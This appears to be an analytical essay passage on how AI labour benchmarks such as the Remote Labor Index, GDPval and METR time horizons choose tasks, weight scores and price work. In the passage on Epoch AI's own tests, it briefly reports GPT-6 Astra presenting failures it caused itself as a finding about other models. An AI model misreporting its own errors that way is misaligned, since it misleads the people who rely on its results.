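The figure for the Remote Labor Index is weak evidence about the full set, because the other 230 projects are private. The threshold for coverage is also low, since a single matching task is enough to cover a job family. A test with 200 programming problems and one legal question would cover both families.

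Computer and mathematical occupations dominate the tests but account for only 7.6% of US employment in the study. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the test examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, puts managers' total pay at about $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice the $564 billion for computer and mathematical workers. The most neglected skills involve dealing with other people, which nearly every job requires.

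GDPval has the widest coverage of the 43 evaluations, partly because it doesn't depend on what clients post online. It avoids some of the filters, but its tasks must still be self-contained work that an evaluator can grade.

### How one system can score 10% or 60%

In a hypothetical example, clients post 1,000 freelance jobs of four kinds, and one AI system attempts them all. One evaluator wants short jobs with clear written instructions and picks 100 writing jobs and 100 coding jobs. Another wants substantial projects with results graders can look at and picks 20 coding jobs and 160 design jobs.

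| Kind of work | Jobs posted | System's success rate | Picked for the text and code test | Picked for the visual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, translation and data entry | 300 | 70% | 100 | 0 |
| Coding | 200 | 50% | 100 | 20 |
| Design, video and 3D models | 300 | 5% | 0 | 160 |
| Team projects and ongoing work with clients | 200 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **System's score** | | **34.5%** | **60%** | **10%** |

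On the text and code test, the system completes 70 writing jobs and 50 coding jobs, or 120 out of 200 (60%). On the visual test, it completes 10 coding jobs and 8 design jobs, or 18 out of 180 (10%). Both evaluators used real jobs and graded them correctly, so a headline could accurately report either percentage as the share of freelance jobs in a test that AI can do. But neither is close to the 34.5% of all posted jobs that the system would complete.

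### What reweighting can correct

An evaluator who knows the true mix of work can correct part of the distortion by reweighting, which means calculating the success rate for each kind of work separately and then averaging the rates in proportion to how common each kind is. With s for the success rate in a kind of work and w for its share of all the work, the corrected score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

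The visual test has eight design jobs for every coding job, but clients posted only three design jobs for every two coding jobs. Weighting the success rates of 50% on coding and 5% on design by the posted proportions changes the test's score to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. The same correction moves the text and code test, which has too few writing jobs, from 60% to 62%, slightly further from the true rate. The corrected scores are still 39 points apart because each test lacks kinds of work that the other includes, and reweighting cannot correct for work that a test left out.

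An evaluator can calculate the range of possible scores on all the jobs by assuming first that the system fails all the missing work, then that it completes all of it. The visual test covers coding and design, which make up 500 of the 1,000 jobs. The system would complete 115 of those 500, so its score on all the jobs could be from 11.5% to 61.5%. The range for the text and code test is 31% to 81%. Combining the two tests narrows the range to between 32.5% and 52.5%, because only the 200 team projects and ongoing jobs are missing. Testing even a few of those jobs would narrow the range further, but adding more writing tasks would not.

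Reweighting also relies on the tasks being typical of their kind. If an evaluation's translation tasks are all simple, giving translation more weight increases the influence of an unrepresentative success rate. Small samples cause a similar problem. If legal work makes up 20% of the market but the test has only four legal tasks, each one determines 5 percentage points of the final score.

The weights may be wrong for the question. Shares of US employment suit a claim about US workers, but Upwork's clients and freelancers are in many countries. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a study of which work AI agents could take over in different countries, points out that O*NET's ratings of each task's importance and frequency come from surveys of US workers. People with the same job title elsewhere may do different tasks with different tools. Earlier estimates of how many people could work from home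 also relied on O*NET, and they were too high for poorer countries, where people in the same occupations use fewer digital tools.

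## The client work that packaged tasks leave out

Even when a job becomes a test task, some of its work is left out. A freelancer's fee pays for more than the finished files. Before the developer could repair the checkout page, she had to win the job, find out exactly what had stopped working and get access to the shop's code. If the repair had broken something else, the owner would have expected her to fix that too. Most evaluations test only whether an AI system can produce the deliverable, but those that use payouts credit it with the whole fee.

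### What the fee covers

The table uses invented details for the checkout repair.

| Part of the job | Checkout repair | Typical test task |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the job | Reading posts and bidding, often without success | The system receives the task |
| Working out what the client wants | Asking which phones and payment methods fail | The brief is complete |
| Getting the material | Requesting access to the code and the payment account | The files are in a folder |
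| Producing the result | Finding and fixing the fault | The same |
| Revisions | Rewording an error message the owner dislikes | The system has one attempt |
| Handover | Installing the fix on the live site and explaining it | The system saves its files |
| Responsibility for faults | Coming back if the fix breaks something | Nothing happens after grading |

Nobody pays a freelancer separately for bidding or for idle days between jobs, so the rate for paid hours has to cover them. If a freelancer wants to earn w for every hour of work and a share u of those hours is unpaid, the rate to charge is

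w / (1 − u).

The developer wanted $40 an hour. If one hour in five is unpaid, she has to charge $50 for each paid hour, which is the rate the four-hour, $200 repair paid. An hour of unpaid bidding and correspondence could therefore explain the whole gap between the payout and the $160 cost of four hours at $40.

The evaluations that use freelance prices don't record unpaid hours, but application numbers give a rough idea of the time spent bidding. In Barach and Horton's data, an average opening drew 35 applications and employers filled about 40% of openings. If each filled opening led to one hire, freelancers sent about 88 applications for every job won. Assuming three minutes per application, that is more than four hours of unpaid work per job. This adds about 6% to the 71 hours that the average hired worker billed on oDesk, but more than 40% to a ten-hour job. Established freelancers probably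 need far fewer applications than newcomers.

Revisions are also a normal part of freelance work. In *Tendem* (2025), the company Toloka hired Upwork freelancers for 94 tasks, such as collecting business contacts and writing market research reports. Reviewers judged 53.2% of the results ready for a client. Another 25.5% needed some edits and 21.3% were unusable without substantial rework, so nearly half of the jobs would have needed another round. That share may be lower on other jobs, because Toloka hired the cheapest acceptable applicants. Toloka also sells a competing service that combines AI with human experts.

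Toloka recorded a median elapsed time of 35 hours between posting a job and receiving the result, including 4.6 hours before anyone started. The median job paid $50, so the freelancers presumably spent much of that time sleeping or working for other clients.

### One attempt against a finished product

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues handled some of the correspondence a freelancer would usually do. They asked the people who had sold them projects for clarifications and requested better copies of blurry input images. The AI agents then received the completed package with the instruction "Do not ask any questions," so an agent that noticed a contradiction in the brief had to guess which version the client meant.

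The agent's single delivery is compared with work that a client accepted, which may have been the freelancer's third draft. Packaging makes the test easier because a complete brief removes the work of finding out what the client wants. It also makes the test harder because the agent can't ask questions or get feedback, which are two ordinary ways to correct a mistake. Packaging could therefore raise or lower the automation rate, but the price is too high for the work that remains.

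SWE-Lancer keeps more of the original job, because the AI system still has to find the cause of a fault. It leaves out competing for the job and being responsible for the fix afterwards. Expensify halves a developer's payment if their fix causes a regression, but a regression that the tests don't catch doesn't reduce the payout credited to an AI system.

GDPval may have less of a mismatch between the price and the work tested. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but seldom write down. They also based the price on hours instead of a fee. The experts reported how long each task takes in real life, which could mean only the time needed to produce the deliverable from the written request, or could also include the meetings that normally come first. If they included the meetings, the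 price covers more work than the test. Otherwise, it covers about the same work.

### The full price for 70% of the hours

Suppose a client pays a freelancer $1,000 for a set of product animations that takes 20 hours, or $50 an hour. If 30% of those hours go to calls, questions and discussing changes, communication accounts for 6 hours and $300 of the fee, and production for 14 hours and $700. The evaluation credits an AI system with the full $1,000 for making acceptable animations from the finished brief, even though the system did only the $700 of production work.

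With c for the share of hours spent on communication, the price of the packaged part is

P × (1 − c).

Crediting an AI with a project's full price overstates the value of the work it did by 11% if client work made up 10% of the price, by 43% if it made up 30%, and by 100% if it made up half. If the share were 30% across the whole Remote Labor Index, the index's $143,991 total would fall to about $100,800. The real share is unknown because the freelancers reported only their total hours for each project.

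The calculation gives an hour of conversation the same value as an hour of animation, which may be wrong. A client may have chosen this freelancer because she quickly understood what the product was for. Polished animations of the wrong feature could be worth nothing to the client.

If c were the same for every project, it would not change a system's share of the total, just as a uniform error in the experts' hours does not. But c probably varies between projects. Suppose a set contains a $1,000 logo, with half of its hours spent on communication, and a $1,000 file conversion, with a tenth of its hours spent that way. A system that completes only the conversion earns 50% of the total at full prices, but 64% ($900 of $1,400) when the prices cover only the packaged parts.

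An evaluator could find the price of a packaged task by advertising it again with the finished brief, no calls and no revisions. The new payout would be for the same work that the AI is tested on. It might be higher than $700, since freelancers could charge extra for the risk that a client rejects the only version they can deliver.

### Shorter prompts and messier files

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detailed instructions in GDPval help by cutting the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed directions such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts rated GPT-5's work worse with the short prompts than with the full ones. GPT-5 struggled most with working out the context for itself.

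The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's main result. It also tested only GPT-5. A professional given the same short prompts would probably have done worse too, at least if they couldn't ask about the missing details. The result shows that complete instructions raised GPT-5's score, but not whether they helped it more than they would help a person.

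In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham found the same limits in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In all three, the AI system works from one fixed prompt and delivers once, without discussing the client's goals. The tasks also leave out the company policies and strategy that an employee would have to keep in mind. APEX-Agents is messier in one respect, because its folders contain duplicates and half-finished work from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems score high on such tests, people will delegate more of the production and spend more of their time planning and checking.

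*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a newer evaluation, includes more of the messiness of real work. Its 130 healthcare and finance tasks start with the kind of short request a colleague might send. Requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. Its tasks come with an average of 20 files in healthcare and 26 in finance, some of them irrelevant, outdated or contradictory, while GDPval's public tasks average about one file.

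One finance task is to decide whether anything should stop an investment fund's first reports from going to the client. Someone had entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appeared to be worth $26 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors and recommended holding the reports back, but missed this one. A freelancer who did the same would have met the literal request without finding the largest error.

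The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. Short requests and messy files only partly explain these low pass rates. To pass, an attempt must meet all of about 50 criteria. When Finley and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the criteria, the system's pass rates rose to 62.4% and 58.3%. The tasks are also longer than GDPval's, at an estimated 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 in finance. GDPval's experiment is better evidence about the effect of context because it changed the prompts while keeping the tasks the same.

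Even in *DAYJOB*, the system can't ask for clarification. Other evaluations include different parts of the job that packaged tasks leave out. Finley and colleagues mention TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company and the agent's coworkers. Upwork's index lets agents revise their work after expert feedback.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested AI systems on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The systems have to gather the context for these tasks themselves. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have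 rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who read the first draft would probably have caught the mistake, but would then have been doing part of the job.

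*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although their index scores are nearly equal. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

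These results come from one small research organisation, and the averages exclude some work that AI can already do there. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

### Jobs that need little conversation

The main counterargument is that many freelance jobs do come as packaged tasks. Bajari and Tadelis's theory predicts fixed prices for work that a buyer can describe cheaply in advance. According to *UpBench*, a typical Upwork post combines a short summary of the task with explicit constraints. Brand and Burnham also consider clean briefs more realistic for freelance projects than for office work, since an outsider starts with little context.

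This reply works well for a translation or a file conversion, where c may be close to zero, but it is weaker for larger projects. The simple jobs in *UpBench* bring in only a small part of the money on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues had to ask for missing material even for projects that freelancers had already finished, though the freelancers may have just forgotten to include some of it in the sale.

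An AI system may also need less of this overhead than a person. It doesn't bid for work or charge for idle days, and it can produce a new draft quickly. In Toloka's comparison, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent took a median of about six minutes to deliver. A client with a vague idea can see what is wrong with a draft and ask for another, which may be easier than writing a full brief.

Someone still has to check the work and ask the client questions. Reviewers judged only 40.4% of ChatGPT Agent's results ready for a client, and Toloka's own service begins with an AI agent that asks the client questions. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, an article about Upwork's study, says it is more useful to know how much human effort it took to get agents to finish a job than how many jobs they finished.

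In the animation example, suppose using an AI system eliminates two of the six hours of communication and leaves the other four to the client. If the client's time is worth $80 an hour, those four hours cost $320, more than the $300 the freelancer charged for all six. The client saves $680, minus the cost of running the system and checking its work, while the evaluation credits the system with $1,000. A client whose time is worth $30 an hour would save $880 before subtracting the same costs.

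## Scoring by tasks, hours or dollars

Even with accurate prices, an evaluator still has to decide how much each task counts towards a system's overall score. Most of the possible choices fit one formula:

S = Σ aᵢsᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here sᵢ is the system's success on task i. It is 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or a value in between if the evaluation gives partial credit. The weight aᵢ is how much the task counts. If every weight is 1, S is the share of tasks completed, which on the Remote Labor Index is the automation rate. If the weights are human hours, S is the time-weighted score, and if they are dollars, S is the dollar-weighted score.

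When every task has the same hourly wage w, the hour and dollar scores are identical, because w cancels:

Σ (w × hᵢ)sᵢ / Σ (w × hᵢ) = Σ hᵢsᵢ / Σ hᵢ

It makes no difference whether w is $15 or $150. The two scores can differ only if some tasks pay more per hour than others. In general,

dollar score = hour score × (implied hourly rate of the completed tasks / implied hourly rate of the whole set).

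GDPval prices every task in an occupation at the same median wage, so its hour and dollar scores are the same within an occupation. They can differ across the whole set if a system does better in well-paid occupations than in poorly paid ones.

### Two systems that swap places

Suppose two AI systems each try three jobs for the shop with the broken checkout page. System A copies the product descriptions and repairs the checkout page but can't build the discount feature. System B builds only the discount feature.

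| Job | Hours | Price | Hourly rate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy product descriptions | 20 | $200 | $10 | Pass | Fail |
| Repair the checkout page | 4 | $200 | $50 | Pass | Fail |
| Build a discount feature | 6 | $600 | $100 | Fail | Pass |
| **Score by tasks** | | | | **67%** | **33%** |
| **Score by hours** | | | | **80%** | **20%** |
| **Score by dollars** | | | | **40%** | **60%** |

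System A leads by tasks and by hours, but System B leads by dollars. The whole set pays $1,000 for 30 hours, or about $33 an hour. System B's one job, the discount feature, pays three times that rate, so its dollar score is three times its hour score. If an evaluator priced all three jobs at $30 an hour, the discount feature would be worth $180 out of $900, and System B's dollar score would fall to 20%, the same as its hour score.

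The owner might reasonably prefer either system. System A takes over most of the work, while System B saves the largest bill.

### Dollars earned on the Remote Labor Index

At launch, Mazeika and colleagues reported both the automation rate and the dollars each system earned out of a possible $143,991.

| System | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of the dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
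| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, typed commands | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, screen and mouse | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every system scored lower by dollars than by projects, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The projects Manus completed cost a little under half the average, so its dollar score is a little under half its automation rate.

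Scoring by dollars instead of completed projects also changes the ranking. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed five projects each, but Sonnet 4.5 earned about 50% more. GPT-5 with typed commands completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. With a screen and mouse, GPT-5 earned exactly as much from two projects as Grok 4 did from five, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

These differences are too small to show which system is better at valuable work. One extra project at the median price of $200 would have closed more than half of the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.

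### The weight of a few large projects

Completing one expensive project can look like a breakthrough when results are scored in dollars. The most expensive project in the Index cost $22,500, or 15.6% of the total cost of all projects. If Manus had completed it in addition to the six projects it did complete, its automation rate would have risen from 2.5% to 2.9%, but its dollar score would have risen from 1.2% to 16.8%.

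A standard way to measure this problem is the effective number of tasks:

n = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

If all weights are equal, n is the number of tasks. The more unequal the weights, the smaller n becomes. The shop's three jobs, weighted by price, count as 1,000² / (200² + 200² + 600²) ≈ 2.3 equally weighted jobs. If success is unrelated to a task's weight, a weighted score is about as uncertain as an unweighted pass rate on n tasks.

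Patwardhan and colleagues report averages and standard deviations for GDPval, which are enough to calculate n. For the Remote Labor Index, n has to be estimated from the averages and medians, assuming that hours and prices are log-normal. Mazeika and colleagues have hours for only 84% of the projects in that index, so a time-weighted score would also leave out the rest.

| Task set | Number of tasks | Effective number by hours | Effective number by dollars |
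|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, full set | 1,320 | 144 | 110 |
| GDPval, gold subset | 220 | 71 | 67 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | about 32 | about 23 |

The Index's dollar figure is rough, but it can't be much too low, because the $22,500 project alone would keep n from exceeding 41 even if all the other projects were tiny.

Claude Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, if the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work. A dollar-weighted score of 41.3% would have a margin of about 20 points. Two systems' dollar-weighted scores could easily differ by 15 points because of luck on a few large projects.

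An evaluator can show how much a dollar-based score depends on the largest task by also reporting the score without it. For example, a system that earned $50,000 on the Index, including the $22,500 project, would score 35% with that project and 23% without it.

Capping the weights at, say, $2,000 would also make the score steadier, but the score would no longer be a share of the money, which was the reason to use dollars.

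### Three scores for the same office work

OmegaUse-OfficeVal is unusual because Zhou and colleagues publish all three scores. Their weighted scores are sums rather than shares, so a time-weighted score of 34.73 means 34.73 hours' worth of credit. Dividing the sums by the totals for all 100 tasks, about 232.4 hours and about $685.60, converts them into percentages.

| | Unweighted score | Time-weighted score | Price-weighted score |
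|---|---|---|---|
| Best human version | 27.79 | 54.45 (23.4%) | 144.61 (21.1%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | 30.13 (13.0%) | 93.51 (13.6%) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | 34.73 (14.9%) | 106.50 (15.5%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | 31.29 (13.5%) | 95.96 (14.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | 27.14 (11.7%) | 79.33 (11.6%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | 30.81 (13.3%) | 76.97 (11.2%) |

GLM-5.2 ranks first when every task counts equally, but third by price and fourth by hours. Qwen3.7-Plus ranks first by both price and hours. MiniMax M3 ranks last by tasks and third by hours. It is also last by price because the work it received credit for pays about $2.50 an hour, compared with $2.95 for the whole set.

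Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model with the best average quality may not capture the most economically important tasks. That is possible, but the margins are small. GLM-5.2 leads by 0.4 points when scored by tasks. Qwen3.7-Plus leads GLM-5.2 by 4.6 hours and $12.99, about as much as full credit on two average tasks. The longest task takes 8.35 hours, so the lead by hours could come from Qwen3.7-Plus doing well and GLM-5.2 doing poorly on that task alone.

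The scores also include partial credit. A model that meets a third of the requirements of a six-hour task gets credit for two hours, although a person may still need nearly six hours to finish the job. The time-weighted score therefore probably overstates how much working time a model would save.

All six rows show lower percentages when tasks are weighted by hours or price, so the humans and the models both did worse on larger tasks. The five models' scores are on average 17% lower when weighted by time and 18% lower when weighted by price. Price and time seem to indicate about equally well where AI does badly on these office tasks. The comparison is rough, because the size of the drop also depends on how much the hours and prices vary.

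### Time horizons

A time horizon is how long a task takes humans when METR predicts that an AI system will succeed at it half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the task's length. That length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts.

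With h for the human time and H for the horizon, the curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (h / H)^k),

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 2 hours and k is 1. The system then has a 50% chance on a 2-hour task, 91% on a 12-minute task and 9% on a 20-hour task.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system spends on them. A system doesn't necessarily succeed on half of its attempts at every task the length of its horizon. Something other than length decided most of GPT-5's outcomes on tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

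A long time horizon can depend on a few long tasks, just as a dollar score can depend on a few expensive projects. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

Errors in the human times also affect the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Horizons are therefore more trustworthy for comparing models over time than for deciding whether a model can do a particular 5-hour job.

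Even equal ratios of time don't represent equal progress. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found below 30 minutes.

A time horizon is informative only if success falls clearly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found such a gentle decline on workplace text tasks that the time horizon depends greatly on the chosen success threshold. In mid-2024, the best models succeeded 60% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. With an 80% threshold, the time horizon never exceeded about five minutes, even for models released more than a year later.

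The gentle slope also makes progress look dramatic when measured by task length. In the same data, the task length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The researchers prefer to report the change in success rates, because with a nearly flat curve, even a very slight rise in success rates would produce an extremely short doubling time.

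### Where longer tasks are harder for AI

Evaluations disagree about how strongly human time predicts AI failure.

| Tasks | Source of the hours | AI success as human hours increase |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Mostly timed attempts | Falls steeply |
| GDPval | Task writers' reports, checked by reviewers | Falls steadily from a peak on tasks of 0–2 hours |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Timed work | Falls, and more sharply for AI than for people |
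| Workplace text tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | Workers' reports | Falls gently |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Freelancers' reports | Stays flat or rises slightly |

A logistic curve fitted to METR's data falls about four times as steeply as one fitted to the workplace text tasks. If the success rate starts at 60%, making tasks ten times longer would lower it to about 34% on METR's slope and about 53% on the workplace slope.

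The Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons for the Remote Labor Index because the models' success didn't fall as tasks got longer. The models couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours.

These examples suggest that the flat result comes from mixing different kinds of work. Success rates could fall with project length within each kind and still look flat overall. Suppose a system completes 40% of short coding projects and 30% of long ones, but only 5% of short music projects and 2% of long ones. If coding makes up 30% of the short projects and half of the long ones, the system completes 15.5% of all short projects and 16% of all long ones. METR's results make this explanation plausible. METR found very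 different horizons in different fields and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

But mixing can't fully explain shallow slopes. When Mertens and colleagues looked at each family of occupations separately, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points in about half of them and had no clear effect in the rest. None had a slope close to METR's. GDPval's win rates also fall with length, even though it mixes 44 occupations.

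Inaccurate hours would also flatten the curve by mixing short projects with long ones. But GDPval's hours are self-reported too, and its win rates still fall with length, so self-reporting doesn't necessarily hide a decline. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical report of hours in their own data would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's slope, and they consider an error that large implausible. Nobody has done the same calculation for the Index, where the errors could be larger or smaller.

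The July results are decent evidence against a steep decline in success on longer Index projects. They are almost no evidence against a gentle decline, because Claude Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects. Among the roughly 200 projects with reported hours, a typical project in the longer half takes about nine times as long as one in the shorter half. With a slope as steep as METR's, Fable 5 would complete about 24% of the shorter half and 10% of the longer half, a gap that would probably be visible. With the gentle slope from the workplace tasks, the gap would be only about 3 points, which chance could easily hide or reverse.

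Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what fills an hour of work. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Freelance projects don't have to meet this standard. A 40-hour project might consist of 80 similar product pictures, and a system that can make one may be able to make them all. In 40 hours of debugging a complex program, by contrast, each fix can reveal a new problem that depends on the earlier ones. A time-weighted score counts both projects equally, although only the debugging is long in the sense METR is trying to measure.

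Even a steep decline doesn't prove that length itself causes failure. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses Toby Ord's proposal that a system has a constant chance of failing for every minute of human work in a task. A system with a 2-hour horizon would then have a 25% chance of success on a 4-hour task and 12.5% on a 6-hour one. The same curve could also arise if long tasks contain more problems that the system can never solve. Comparing different tasks can't separate these explanations, but running the system repeatedly on the same tasks can help. The distinction matters because splitting a long job into short ones would make it easier if the risk of failure builds up over time, but not if the system can't do one of the steps.

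METR has been adding tasks for which length may be a poor guide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of work related to AI research. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations and scoring arguments both depend heavily on judgement, which hours don't measure.

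There is even less evidence that price predicts where AI fails. On the Remote Labor Index, expensive projects are usually long, so if hours don't predict failure, price probably doesn't predict it well either. Price also varies with location and bargaining. Within one kind of work, such as software, human time is the better choice. For a mixed set, the type of work, such as code or music, is probably a more useful guide than length or price.

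### Choosing a weight for the question

No weighting is right for every purpose, so the choice should follow from what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often would the system complete a job picked at random from this set? | Share of tasks |
| Which of two systems is more reliable on these tasks? | Share of tasks, which has the smallest margin of error |
| How much of the human working time is in tasks the system can complete? | Time-weighted score |
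| How much of what clients paid went to projects the system can complete? | Dollar-weighted score, using payouts |
| How much of an employer's wage bill for these tasks is for work the system can complete? | Dollar-weighted score, using hours and wages |
| How long a piece of work can someone hand over? | Time horizon, for one kind of work in which success falls with length |

A company choosing a system for many small repairs should look at the share of tasks each system completes. Adding a $32,000 feature to its test would mostly measure work the company never orders. Hours are more useful to a staffing manager who wants to know which teams AI could affect, because a long, poorly paid task can occupy more people than a short, expensive one. The dollar-weighted score is more relevant to a client with a fixed budget, as long as the test's mix of projects resembles what the client buys.

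Readers can choose their own weights only if evaluators publish the result, hours and price for each task. Zhou and colleagues released the hours and prices for all 100 of their office tasks. They note that GDPval's public release has no hours or dollar values for individual tasks, and that the Remote Labor Index gives them only for its ten public projects. The Index's other 230 projects are private so that AI systems can't train on them, but its developers could still publish success rates by price and length without revealing any project's contents.

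## What a dollar total says about economic value

At launch, Manus, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, completed projects for which people had charged roughly $1,720. Nobody paid Manus this amount, though Mazeika and colleagues call it "dollars earned". They also describe the Index's $143,991 total as the profit from completing every project. An AI system that can do the work might earn much less from it than people charged, or add much more to the economy.

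### How cheap supply changes the price

Clients agreed to most of these prices when only people could do the work. If several companies sold AI systems that could do it for a few dollars, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running the systems.

Suppose clients on a small marketplace buy 100 logos a month from freelancers at $200 each. Every $2 off the price brings in one more buyer, and nobody would pay more than $400. With P for the price, the number of logos sold is

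Q = 200 − P / 2.

AI systems then start making acceptable logos for $20 each, including the cost of checking them, and competing sellers charge exactly that.

| | Freelancers at $200 | AI systems at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Logos sold in a month | 100 | 190 |
| Total paid | $20,000 | $3,800 |
| Value to buyers beyond what they pay | $10,000 | $36,100 |

An AI system would score $20,000 on a test made from the original 100 logos. Sellers would receive only $3,800 a month, but buyers would be $26,100 better off. Of that gain, $18,000 is the saving on the 100 logos they would have bought anyway, and $8,100 comes from the 90 logos that used to be too expensive.

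The freelancers lose $20,000 in income. If they can earn $16,000 elsewhere in the same time, they are $4,000 worse off and the overall gain is $22,100. If they find no other work, the overall gain is $6,100.

The test's $20,000 would forecast revenue well if one company owned the only capable system. That company could take all 100 jobs by charging just under $200 each, and a lower price would only reduce its profit given this demand.

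Company spending suggests that AI suppliers receive much less than the freelancers did. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records from the expense-management company Ramp to compare firms that relied heavily on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT with firms that used them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the most reliant firms had added about $0.03 of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic for every $1 they cut from freelance marketplaces, and the next most reliant group had added $0.30. At those rates, replacing the freelancers on all the projects in the Remote Labor Index would bring AI suppliers about $4,300 to $43,200.

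The lower ratio is probably too low. Stevens also estimates that in the most reliant firms, the AI share of spending rose by 0.8 percentage points while the freelance share fell by 15 points, which implies about $0.05 more AI spending for each dollar less spent on freelancers. He could not see what firms paid staff to run the AI tools, and he left out models bought from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Firms that spent an unusually large share on freelancers in one quarter would also probably have spent less later even without AI.

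Prices can also fall when people keep the work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, suggests that when clients use the same AI tools as workers, the price comes to depend on how long the work takes with those tools. If the shop owner knows that an AI assistant cuts the checkout repair from four hours to one, the developer may struggle to charge $200 for it.

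Freelance pay records may miss much of the fall in demand. Brookings reported that freelancers exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, which works out to only about 3% less per contract. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a much larger drop in job posts, 21% for automatable writing and coding work relative to more manual jobs.

Clients who write text with a chatbot pay almost nothing for it, but that price never appears on a freelance marketplace. Chin and colleagues found that content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but about 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. An evaluator who collected new payouts today would therefore see only what clients pay for the writing they still outsource, which may be the most expensive part.

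### What the buyer gains

The value an AI system adds also depends on what would have happened without it. The table shows what a buyer gains when an AI system fixes the broken checkout page, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

| Without the AI system | Gain to the buyer |
|---|---|
| The freelancer would have fixed the page just as quickly for $200 | $200 |
| The freelancer would have fixed it three days later for $200 | $6,200, including $6,000 of profit |
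| A hobby club with the same fault would have left it broken, because the repair was worth only $50 to them | $50 |

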